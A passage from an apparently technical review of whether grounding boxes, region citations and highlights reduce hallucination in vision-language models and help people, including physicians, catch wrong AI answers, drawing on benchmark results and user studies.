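| Llama-3, captions only | 13.3% → 12.3% | 26.7% → 23.7% | 1.84 → 1.59 |
| Llama-3, both | 12.5% → 12.5% | 28.2% → 24.5% | 1.96 → 1.64 |
| Phi-3, captions only | 13.2% → 11.3% | 28.7% → 25.8% | 1.96 → 1.70 |
| Phi-3, both | 12.3% → 11.8% | 28.8% → 25.7% | 1.97 → 1.69 |
| Vicuna, captions only | 12.6% → 11.2% | 26.2% → 24.2% | 1.76 → 1.59 |
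| Vicuna, both | 12.6% → 11.5% | 26.3% → 22.9% | 1.79 → 1.52 |

Hallucination fell a little in most cases, but the captions also became less informative. For Phi-3, which had the largest drop in this table, the published averages are equivalent to about 7 fewer invented objects and 19 fewer real ones in every 100 captions. On MSCOCO, coverage fell by 5 to 8 points, while the hallucination rate rose for some models and fell for others.

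The boxes may not have caused either change. The only captions with boxes in the models' training came from Flickr30k Entities, so asking for boxes probably also made the models write in the style of those captions. A fairer comparison would include captions in the Flickr30k style without boxes.

Individual captions show why requiring a box does so little to prevent hallucination. For one painting, a Vicuna model described a woman who wasn't there and drew a box for her. For another image, it wrote "two elephants" and drew the second box around a rhino. In a third, it boxed an apple correctly but wrongly called it peeled. A model that describes a nonexistent object can also make up plausible box coordinates for it. If the box follows its phrase, as in Kosmos-2's markup, the false words are already in the caption before the model generates the coordinates.

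In *Faithful-First Reasoning, Planning, and Acting for Multimodal LLMs*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested newer models with ordinary step-by-step reasoning and with grounded chain-of-thought, in which the steps come with boxes. An automatic checker scored how many of the mentioned objects seemed to be in the image. With grounding, the average score over four benchmarks rose from 48 to 53 out of 100 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, stayed at 46 for LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B and fell from 47 to 33 for InternVL3-8B. InternVL3's fall came entirely from two of the benchmarks, so it may reflect trouble with the format more than an increase in invented objects. Either way, asking for boxes didn't reliably improve the score.

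### Regions supplied before the answer

Developers can also find the relevant objects or regions first and give them to the model as input. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Evidence Prompting Mitigates Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models*, turn the output of small, specialised vision models into text and add it to the prompt. They argue that many hallucinations come from confusing similar things, such as a bicycle and a motorcycle, which the small models are better at telling apart. They report that the added text makes the larger model's answers more precise and shifts its attention away from misleading parts of the image. Woo, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Visual Prompt Engineering for Mitigating Object Hallucination*, instead draw cues such as boxes or circles on the image.

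Giving a model text from a detector helps only when the text is right or the model can override it. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested three models with prompts that overstated the number of objects in an image, such as a request to describe four waterlilies when the image showed three. The models often corrected the number when there were few objects, but they repeated the prompt's mistake more often as the number of objects grew.

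The researchers wrote those false counts themselves, but a detector's mistake would reach the model in the same form. The risk seems greatest in crowded scenes, where a model would most need a detector's help. Switching off a small set of attention heads reduced the errors by at least 40%. This might also make a model less responsive to correct detector output, since those heads copy text from the prompt.

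*GroundSight* (Chen, Chen and Hong, 2025) supplies a cropped image instead of text. It works with photographs from smart glasses and questions that often need outside knowledge, such as how many passengers a red car can seat. The system uses Grounding DINO to find the object in the question, crops the image around it and searches a database for similar pictures. In one example, a search with the whole street scene returned the town of Ocean Grove, New Jersey, while a search with the crop returned a Toyota Prius v. Llama-3.2-Vision-11B then uses the search results to answer the question.

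This raised accuracy from 22.2% to 25.6%. The percentages are consistent with the newer version of the dataset, which has 1,938 questions, and would mean that correct answers rose from 430 to 497.

The paper also reports that the hallucination rate fell from 65.8% to 13.9%, but this came from a different change. The developers trained the model to say "I don't know" to types of question it usually got wrong, such as who invented a kind of tape, which a box around the tape could not answer. "Hallucination" here means any wrong answer, so a model that refused every question would have a rate of zero.

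Refusing would also raise the model's combined score in the paper, which gives 1 for a perfect answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. The starting model gave nearly three wrong answers for every right one, so it could have scored at most −0.44. The model mainly learned what to do when evidence is missing, as FaithTwI did with its worked examples of bad crops.

### Checking objects with a detector

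A checking program can use post-hoc grounding to look for invented objects. The FaithAct method in the *Faithful-First* paper works like this:

1. The model reasons about a question step by step.
2. A language model lists the objects that each step mentions.
3. A classifier built on CLIP estimates the probability $c_p$ that each object is somewhere in the image.
4. Grounding DINO searches for the object and returns boxes, the best of which has confidence $c_g$.
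5. The system combines the two numbers and tells the model which objects exist, where they are and how many there are. The model then rewrites its reasoning using only those objects.

The combined confidence is

$$c = 0.7\,c_p + 0.3\,c_g$$

An object counts as present if $c$ is above 0.6 and absent if it is below 0.4. In one example, the model first described a yellow bicycle and no cars. After the check, it correctly described a black bicycle and two cars.

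Li and colleagues report large gains, but they measured them with the same classifier and detector that guided the rewriting. If these tools wrongly detect a dog in an image, the model keeps the dog in its answer and its score rises. The table shows this score alongside results from two benchmarks that don't depend on the tools. MMHal-Bench tests for hallucination and has its own rating of the answers, and RealWorldQA consists of questions about ordinary scenes.

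| Model | Checker's score on MMHal-Bench | MMHal-Bench rating | Correct on RealWorldQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 53.3 → 66.5 | 3.40 → 3.48 | 70.1% → 74.5% |
| InternVL3-8B | 53.2 → 61.7 | 3.61 → 3.58 | 70.8% → 71.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 30.6 → 39.9 | 3.41 → 3.46 | 68.1% → 67.8% |

The checker's score rose by 9 to 13 points on MMHal-Bench, while the benchmark's own rating barely changed. Part of the rise may come from shorter responses, since Qwen's average response on the benchmark fell from 200 tokens to 113. The method also takes 1.8 to 4.3 times as long as ordinary reasoning.

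Under this formula, the system could confirm an absent object. Suppose a model's answer includes a dog that is not in the street scene, and Grounding DINO mistakes a furry bag for a dog with a confidence of 0.80. If the classifier's score is an uncertain 0.55, the combined value is 0.385 + 0.24, or 0.625, and the dog counts as present. The system then gives the model a box for the dog and confirmation that it exists, which makes the hallucination harder to correct.

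The detector also can't stop a hallucinated object from passing when the classifier's confidence is high enough. A classifier confidence of 0.86 gives 0.7 × 0.86 = 0.602, so the object passes even if Grounding DINO finds nothing. The classifier was trained on POPE, where it was 99.8% accurate, but it may do worse on other kinds of photographs. Removing either the classifier or the detector lowered the checker's score for Qwen by 3 to 4 points on the two benchmarks in the table.

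The check covers only whether an object exists. It would accept "the boy holds a red umbrella" in the scene with two umbrellas, because the scene contains a boy and a red umbrella. Li and colleagues list attributes and relations as future work.

### Disrupting the region behind each phrase

Medical reports need a different kind of check, because many of their worst errors are false denials. A report that says "no pleural effusion" about a patient with fluid around the lungs has invented no object, so a search for invented objects would find nothing wrong. Zou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models*, built a method called CLEAR that tests every phrase, positive or negative, by disturbing the part of the image that it seems to describe:

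1. A program splits the model's report or answer into short clinical phrases.
2. MAIRA-2 proposes a region for each phrase. If it finds none, CLEAR uses the whole image.
3. CLEAR blurs that region and gives the altered image to the original model with the same instruction.
4. It compares the new text with the old phrase and looks for changes in meaning, such as a lost "no".
5. A separate medical image-and-text model scores how well the phrase fits the image before and after blurring.
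6. A small trained classifier turns these measurements into a risk that the phrase is a hallucination.

CLEAR alters the region only to test the phrase and doesn't treat the region as evidence that the phrase is true. The test resembles the necessity tests for region citations but has a different purpose. If "the heart is normal in size" remains in the output when the heart is blurred, the model may have written it by default, without relying on that region. CLEAR gave this phrase a risk of 0.80 for a patient with an enlarged heart.

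Dependence and truth can come apart, which limits what the blurring can reveal by itself:

| Phrase | After blurring | What the change suggests | Is that right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True finding, read from the region | Changes | Supported | Yes |
| False finding, written out of habit | Stays | Hallucination | Yes |
| False finding, from a shadow that looks like fluid | Changes | Supported | No |
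| True statement that there is no fluid | Stays | Hallucination | No |

The test therefore suits statements that the model would make about almost any patient. It is much weaker when the model used the region but misinterpreted it. The classifier can use other information to correct these cases, including how well the phrase fitted the original image.

Zou and colleagues compared CLEAR with eight other hallucination detectors on four models and four datasets. Their main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated phrase gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen supported one, so guessing scores 50%. CLEAR had the best AUROC in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. On chest X-ray reports that Google's MedGemma model generated for MIMIC-CXR, CLEAR scored 79.8%. VASE, the strongest of the other detectors, scored 76.6% by measuring how much the meaning of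 a model's answers varies. CLEAR's scores ranged from 68% to 80%, so it would still rank many pairs of phrases in the wrong order.

Two language models labeled the outputs in these tests by comparing each with a reference answer, and Zou and colleagues kept a label only when both models agreed. A true finding missing from the reference could therefore count as a hallucination. The team also made a smaller test of 200 phrases, which two clinicians reviewed. Half the phrases were supported, and the rest had one detail changed, such as left to right or "no fluid" to "fluid". CLEAR scored 80.1% on the phrases from reports and 82.1% on those from answers, each about 3 points above the better of two competing methods.

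Another published measure, AUPRC, makes CLEAR look stronger than it is, because AUPRC depends on how common hallucinations are. CLEAR's AUPRC reached 90% for the MedGemma reports. On MIMIC-CXR reports from another model, Lingshu, a simple method based on word probabilities ranked phrases worse than chance (an AUROC of 41%) but still had an AUPRC of 72%, which suggests that well over half of the phrases were labeled as hallucinations.

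Phrases that deny a finding or call something normal appeared in 80% of CLEAR's false alarms and 87% of the hallucinations it missed. Models write many such phrases, so these shares don't prove that the phrases are harder for CLEAR to judge. There is good reason to expect that they are, because a clear lung often still shows nothing to report after blurring, so "no consolidation" stays in the text whether or not the model looked at the lung.

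It is also unclear how much the blurring itself contributes. A light blur, heavy blur, solid mask and random noise all gave nearly the same results, with AUROC between 79.6% and 79.8% for MedGemma on MIMIC-CXR. Zou and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness, but the results would also be similar if the classifier relied mostly on things that no mask affects, such as whether a phrase asserts or denies a finding. A size-matched control would help separate these explanations, but the paper doesn't report one.

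## Whether visible regions help people catch wrong answers

Programs such as CLEAR check a model's statements without involving the reader. A region citation lets the reader do the checking. Someone sees the answer "red" and a box around an umbrella, and decides whether to accept the answer. The argument that this helps people catch errors has four premises:

1. The reader looks at the region.
2. What the region shows lets the reader judge the claim.
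3. Looking at the region takes less effort than searching the whole image or document.
4. When the answer is wrong, the region shows that it is wrong.

Researchers who study grounding often assume that visible regions help people catch wrong answers. For example, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) assert in *Towards Visual Text Grounding of Multimodal Large Language Model* that the ability to locate relevant regions is essential for accurate and verifiable responses. Their benchmark, TRIG, compares a model's boxes with reference boxes, so it doesn't measure whether readers catch more errors with boxes than without.

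### Wrong answers with convincing boxes

The fourth premise is the weakest, because many errors leave no trace in the region:

| Error | What the box shows | Can a reader catch it from the box? |
|---|---|---|
| The model calls the woman's red umbrella blue | A red umbrella | Yes, at a glance |
| The model mistakes a harmless shadow on an X-ray for pneumonia | A real shadow | Only with enough training |
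| The model adds up hourly rates incorrectly | The correct rates | Only by redoing the sum |
| The model overlooks evidence outside the box | Real evidence for the wrong answer | No |

In the first three rows, the model cites the right region but misreads it or reasons badly from it. Readers are more likely to notice the error when the region is easy to interpret, as when the answer is a colour. A doctor who can't tell a harmless shadow from pneumonia will see a shadow inside the box, which may seem to confirm a wrong diagnosis of pneumonia.

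The last row is worse because the box can give a reader good reason to accept a wrong answer. Suppose someone photographs a bakery and asks whether it is open. The model answers "yes" and draws a tight box around an "Open" sign in the window, but a handwritten note on the door, outside the box, reads "Closed today". A reader who looks only at the box would miss the note. Without the box, the same reader might have spent longer searching the whole photograph and found it.

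A bad citation can also make a correct answer look wrong, as GPT-5.4's did for the $170 rate in CiteVQA.

### Trust, speed and two kinds of accuracy

Experiments on explanations measure several outcomes that are easy to confuse:

- **Trust** is how far people say they believe the model or would rely on it.
- **Speed** is how long they take to decide.
- **Accuracy on correct answers** is how often they accept an answer that is right.
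- **Accuracy on wrong answers** is how often they reject an answer that is wrong.

Only people's accuracy on the model's wrong answers measures how well they detect errors. When it falls, overreliance rises, because people are accepting more wrong answers. Someone who accepts every answer is fast, reports high trust and scores 100% on correct answers, but catches no errors. If the model is right 90% of the time, that person is also right 90% of the time, so high overall accuracy does not rule out overreliance.

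Many studies report only trust or preference. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, a systematic review, covers seven studies of medical imaging. Four found that explanations were associated with higher trust, two found little or no effect, and one was inconclusive. Higher trust is an improvement only if people withhold it when the model is wrong. *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024) had people rate and rank two ways of linking an answer to its source text, numbered sentences and coloured highlights. This ranking shows which display people prefer, but they may prefer one that misleads them.

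Researchers can also test whether people judge the evidence correctly. In a laboratory study with 15 participants, *Attribution Gradients* (2025) pointed each person to one claim in an answer and asked how well the evidence supported it. The options ranged from the claim being almost certainly true to the evidence not justifying it, and an external judge decided which option was correct. A similar question about a boxed image region would measure whether readers can distinguish a region that supports the answer from one that is only relevant to it.

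### Highlights in written answers

*HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) compared answers with and without highlights. Its method prompts a language model to mark the key facts in a question and the matching facts in its step-by-step answer. Software displays the marks as coloured highlights, so a reader can see which part of the question each statement relies on.

The researchers chose 120 highlighted responses to arithmetic and reading questions, half of them correct, and made a plain copy of each by removing the highlights. They randomly assigned 63 students to see only highlighted or only plain responses. Each student judged ten responses and had up to two minutes for each.

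| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on correct answers | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Accuracy on wrong answers | 54.8% | 72.2% |
| Average time | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |

Students who saw highlights were faster and accepted more of the correct answers, but they accepted 45% of the wrong ones, compared with 28% without highlights. The gap between how often students accepted right and wrong answers shrank from 51 percentage points to 39, so the highlights made them worse at telling the two apart, not just more inclined to say "correct".

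The loss on wrong answers is also better established than the gain on correct ones. If the published spreads are standard deviations across students and the groups were about equal in size, the loss is about 2.6 standard errors, while the gain is less than one and could easily be due to chance.

Nguyen and colleagues point out that models are usually right, and estimate that highlights would still improve people's overall accuracy on real datasets. The published figures imply that this happens only when the model is right more than about 75% of the time:

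$$5.7\,p > 17.4\,(1-p) \quad\Rightarrow\quad p > 0.75$$

Here $p$ is the share of correct answers, and the two numbers are the gain on correct answers and the loss on wrong ones, in percentage points. For a model that is right 90% of the time, students would judge about 82% of answers correctly with highlights and 78% without. But with highlights they would miss about 45 of every 100 wrong answers, instead of 28. They would also do worse overall than someone who accepted every answer without reading it.

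The type of error may explain part of the result. Nguyen and colleagues attribute most hallucinations in the arithmetic questions to faulty calculation or invalid inference. The model can copy and highlight every number from the question correctly, then make a mistake in the next step. Checking the highlights confirms that the facts match the question but doesn't test the calculation.

Unlike region citations, these highlights link text to text, and they save little searching because the reader can read the whole question in seconds. A box in a forty-page contract saves much more searching, so it might help more, but the reader also leaves more of the document unread.

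*The Illusion of Competence* (Sieker, Junker and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment with a similar result. Bansal and colleagues (2021) gave people an AI system's recommendations on text classification and question answering, sometimes with words highlighted as an explanation. The explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct.

### Boxes on chest X-rays

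A randomised experiment in 2022 tested boxes with 220 physicians in the United States, 132 of them radiologists and 88 in internal or emergency medicine. Each physician read eight chest X-rays. After opening each one, they received advice from a simulated AI system, which was correct for six and wrong for two. They could accept, change or reject the advice.

Some physicians saw a box around the area that the advice supposedly relied on. The others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis next to the patient's own. These are the results:

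| | Boxes | Example X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis after correct advice | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Correct diagnosis after wrong advice | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Time on correct advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Time on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

Boxes clearly helped more than example X-rays when the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, about three in four diagnoses were wrong with either display. The small difference between the displays could be chance. Treating each diagnosis as independent gives a 95% confidence interval from about 11 percentage points worse with boxes to 6 points better, so the experiment can't rule out a sizeable harm or a modest benefit.

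When the advice was correct, the boxes may have improved accuracy by making physicians readier to accept it, rather than by helping them check it. The researchers also measured how quickly physicians moved towards or away from the advice, as a sign of reliance without verification. Physicians with boxes agreed more quickly, whether the advice was right or wrong.

When the advice was right, boxes helped physicians who weren't radiologists only if the system reported high confidence, and helped radiologists only if it reported low confidence. The boxes were also tighter at high confidence, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the reported confidence from the effect of a tighter box.

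One of the X-rays was normal, but the wrong advice for it was a diagnosis of pneumonia. Among physicians who received that advice, 6 of 28 made the correct diagnosis when it came with a box, and 11 of 28 did when it came with an example X-ray. These numbers are too small to show a difference, but the case illustrates how a box can mark a precise location for a problem that doesn't exist.

This study comes close to testing region citations, but expert radiologists drew its boxes to look realistic, even for wrong advice, while a model's boxes may be badly placed in ways that alert a reader. The study also had no group that received advice without an explanation, so the results can't show whether boxes are better or worse than no explanation.

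*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* compared annotated X-rays with plain ones. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*, 223 physicians each read eight X-rays. Annotations improved the diagnoses of physicians who weren't radiologists. But all of the advice was correct, so the study measured only whether annotations help people accept good advice.

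Wrong advice misleads physicians even when no image region is marked. In *Do as AI say*, human experts wrote all of the diagnostic advice, but some of it was labeled as coming from an AI system. Radiologists rated the advice labeled as AI lower in quality, but inaccurate advice lowered physicians' diagnostic accuracy whatever its label. A box around the supporting region would have to overcome this effect to help physicians catch wrong answers.

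### Heat maps and written explanations

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, did include a condition without explanations. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had training in chest X-rays but mostly weren't specialist radiologists. Each read 80 X-rays in four sets of 20, with a different display for each set:

- the AI system's suggestion alone, such as "pneumonia"
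- the suggestion and a heat map
- the suggestion and a written explanation
- the suggestion with both

The suggestions were correct for 70% of the X-rays. The participants believed that each set came from a different AI system, but the underlying classifier was always the same. Three radiologists had also rated how much correct information each explanation contained. The researchers split the explanations at the median rating, which gives four combinations:

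| | More accurate explanation | Less accurate explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct suggestion | Convincing | Confusing |
| Wrong suggestion | Misleading | Revealing |

The argument for region citations depends on wrong answers falling into the "revealing" cell. They often did in this study, since wrong suggestions generally came with less accurate explanations. But some wrong suggestions came with explanations containing a lot of correct information, which could mislead people.

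Averaged over all X-rays, the four displays made no significant difference. The averages hid effects in opposite directions, which these comparisons bring out:

| Situation | Effect on participants' accuracy |
|---|---|
| Wrong suggestion | Written explanations were 6.2 points worse than heat maps and 7.3 points worse than both together |
| Wrong suggestion with a more accurate explanation | People agreed with the suggestion 10.1 points more often with a written explanation than with none |
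| Correct suggestion with a less accurate explanation | Written explanations were 6.6 points better than heat maps and 5.7 points better than both together |

Written explanations made people more likely to agree with a suggestion, which helped when it was right and hurt when it was wrong. Heat maps seemed to give people more information for judging a suggestion. A poor map sometimes helped participants recognise a bad suggestion, but it also led them to doubt some good ones.

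Combining a heat map with text worked best when the quality of the explanation matched that of the suggestion. In these convincing and revealing cases, accuracy was 6.3 points higher than with no explanation. When the two didn't match, in the misleading and confusing cases, accuracy fell by 3.9 points, although that result was not quite statistically significant. With heat maps alone, accuracy fell by 4.9 points in those cases.

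People's preferences were a poor guide to these effects. Participants ranked the system with written explanations highest on average and the one with heat maps lowest. They also thought the heat-map system was 17% less accurate than the written-explanation system, although the two systems' suggestions were equally accurate. Explanations did not save time either. The average decision took 36.0 seconds with no explanation, 39.6 with a heat map, 42.8 with text and 43.1 with both.

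Applying these results to boxes requires caution. The heat maps were Grad-CAM measurements of a classifier, not region citations, and they were coarse because the method used a 7 × 7 grid. Kayser and colleagues selected cases to include many levels of explanation quality, so the four combinations occurred at different rates than they would in practice. The researchers also asked after every case whether the explanation had been useful, partly to make people engage with it, whereas a reader at work might not look at it at all.

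In one part of *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a pilot study of breast X-rays, radiologists could consult a heat map. They did so frequently, often before looking at the AI system's suggestion. Yet diagnostic errors didn't differ significantly between the experimental groups. Across the study, radiologists were right 78% of the time after a correct suggestion and wrong 72% of the time after an incorrect one. People can therefore look at visible regions without getting much better at catching errors.

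### Evidence from displays that are less like boxes

HIVE (2022) tested heat maps and prototypes. Prototypes explain a classification by showing similar parts of other images. According to Sieker and colleagues, the main finding was that these visual explanations didn't let people distinguish correct predictions from incorrect ones. With a prototype, the reader has to judge whether two image parts are similar in a way that matters. Checking a region citation, such as a box around a red umbrella, is simpler, so people might do better with it. A tight box also narrows down which details mattered, which is unclear from the bright area of a heat map.

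Sieker and colleagues studied written explanations for answers about images. They gave some systems greyscale versions of colour photographs and computer-generated scenes, but showed people the originals. They used only questions that a system had answered correctly in colour and wrongly in greyscale, so they knew that missing colour had caused each error. Given a greyscale summer scene, one system answered "fall" and explained that the trees were green and the grass was dry.

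Eighty people saw only the answers, and another 80 also saw explanations. Each person judged 32 items and rated several qualities of the system, including its ability to recognise colours and its overall competence. If explanations had helped people notice the fault, they should have lowered the colour ratings in particular. Instead, explanations generally made the systems seem more competent, regardless of their actual performance. Unlike a test of region citations, the study used explanations that were sentences without regions, and it mainly tested whether people could identify a system's weakness, which is harder than rejecting a single answer.

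An experiment from October 2026 moved closer to evidence that people can inspect. Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026), in *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, asked 56 people, mostly computer science students, about seven short videos each. Half of them saw a written answer. The others also saw a graph of the people, objects and actions in the video, which they could edit. After each answer, participants rated their trust and said what they would do with a similar task in future:

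| Choice | Share of 392 responses |
|---|---|
| Reject the AI system's help | 29% |
| Use it but verify the result | 59% |
| Delegate the task fully | 12% |

People who saw the graph chose greater delegation, with estimated odds 81 times as high (95% confidence interval 21 to 313). That figure compares a person with and without the graph, holding their general inclination to delegate fixed. People varied greatly in that inclination, so the difference across the whole group would be much smaller, with odds perhaps five times as high by a standard approximation.

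This result can't show whether the graph helped people notice mistakes. The study measured what people intended to do, and the analysis didn't separate their choices after right and wrong answers. Only 13 participants were in the groups that received deliberate errors, and 10 of them had the graph. Assignment to groups also wasn't fully random, because it balanced group sizes, and Chiatti and colleagues treat the comparison as exploratory.

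The graph also differs from a region citation because it shows the system's interpretation of the video, so an error such as "the person put down the book" could appear in both the written answer and the graph. A box directs the reader to the original pixels, where they may see that the answer is wrong. However, a graph can show the order of several events, which a single box can't.

### People who cannot see the image

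Someone who can't see a region has to rely on another program or person to inspect the image and report the result.

He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *Believing without Seeing*, tested whether quality scores could help. Their participants had to decide whether a model's answer was correct without seeing the image. The researchers scored the model's written explanation in two ways:

- **Visual fidelity** is the share of visual details in the explanation that a second model confirms when it looks at the image.
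- **Contrastiveness** measures whether the explanation favours the model's answer over the alternatives.

To calculate contrastiveness, a program hides the answer in the explanation and estimates how strongly the remaining text supports each option:

$$\text{Contrastiveness} = \frac{P(\text{explanation supports the model's answer})}{\sum_a P(\text{explanation supports option } a)}$$

In one example, a model answers "noon" about a photograph when the correct answer is "afternoon". Its explanation mentions a clock but not the time it shows. The second model confirms only half of the visual details, so visual fidelity is 0.50. The explanation supports "noon" with a probability of 0.98, but it also supports "afternoon" with a probability of 0.72, so contrastiveness is only 0.57. The product of the two scores is about 0.29.

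Showing people this product with the explanation raised their accuracy at judging the answers by 11.1 percentage points and reduced how often they believed wrong answers by 15.4 points. Describing the explanation's quality in words improved their decisions further.

The display makes people depend on another model's opinion of the image, whereas a box points them to the evidence itself. The scores also separated right from wrong answers poorly on VizWiz, a set of questions from blind and low-vision people. Averaged over three models, the product was 0.30 higher for right answers than for wrong ones on A-OKVQA, a set of general questions, but only 0.06 higher on VizWiz. GPT-4o's wrong answers on VizWiz had slightly higher scores than its right ones. The benefit could therefore be much smaller for blind and low-vision people, who need it most.

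*Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied how 11 blind people used Be My AI, an app that describes photographs and answers follow-up questions. The participants practised in a laboratory, used the app for ten days and then discussed their experiences. When an output was unclear or a photograph unusable, they asked again or took another picture. Conversations averaged three turns and sometimes reached 21. Each turn took effort, partly because the app's responses were typically ten times as long as the participants' messages. Participants also wanted ways to verify answers when the stakes were high.

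Coordinates would do little to meet that need. The participants had trouble with descriptions based on the edges of the photograph and wanted locations described relative to themselves. A system could translate a box into "on the shelf to your right", which would help someone reach for a jar. But that description could also be wrong, so the person would still have to check it by touch, with a new photograph or with someone else's help. Seven of the participants identified as legally blind, which can include people with some sight, so an enlarged region might help some of them.

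### When a check is worth the effort

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that so many displays fail because an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) adds that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, so an explanation should reduce overreliance when it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone, or when a mistake would be serious enough to justify the effort.

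A simple version of this idea says that a reader will check an answer if

$$p \cdot d \cdot b > c$$

where $p$ is how likely the reader thinks a mistake is, $d$ is the chance that the check would reveal it, $b$ is the benefit of catching it and $c$ is the cost of checking. Suppose a manager asks for an hourly rate in a forty-page contract. The manager thinks that 5% of answers are wrong, expects a check to reveal any error, and would save 20 minutes by catching one. A check is then worth up to 60 seconds. Searching the contract takes five minutes, so the manager accepts the answer. With a box around the right row of the price table, the check takes ten seconds and becomes worthwhile.

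The box can also make checking seem less worthwhile by making the answer look more reliable. If the manager then puts the chance of an error at 0.5%, a check is worth only six seconds, and the manager skips it. The experiment on highlighted text fits this pattern, since students decided faster but missed more errors, although it can't show whether they checked less or checked the wrong thing.

A quick check still misses the error if the region doesn't reveal it. If an amendment on another page has replaced the price table, the manager can check the boxed row correctly and still accept an outdated rate. The reader then overestimates $d$, and making the useless check easier only makes it more attractive.

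If this account is right, region citations should help most with small, easily recognised details in large images or long documents, such as a licence plate in a street scene or a number in a table. They should help much less when the reader needs training to interpret the region, when the answer involves a calculation, or when the evidence is spread across the image. For example, if the answer is "there is no dog" and the box surrounds the whole photograph, the reader still has to search all of it.

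It also suggests showing the reader evidence against an answer. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2024) tried this with text in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. They asked 80 crowdworkers to check factual claims using either a language model's explanation or a search engine. People worked faster with the explanations and were about as accurate overall, but they relied too much on wrong explanations. This overreliance fell when the model explained both why a claim might be true and why it might be false, but people still did not do significantly better than with the search engine. Adding explanations to search results had no advantage over search results alone.

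For the bakery photograph, the equivalent would be one box around the "Open" sign and another around the note on the door. The reader would see the conflict immediately, but only if the model had detected the note. A model that missed it while answering might miss it again when prompted for evidence against its answer.
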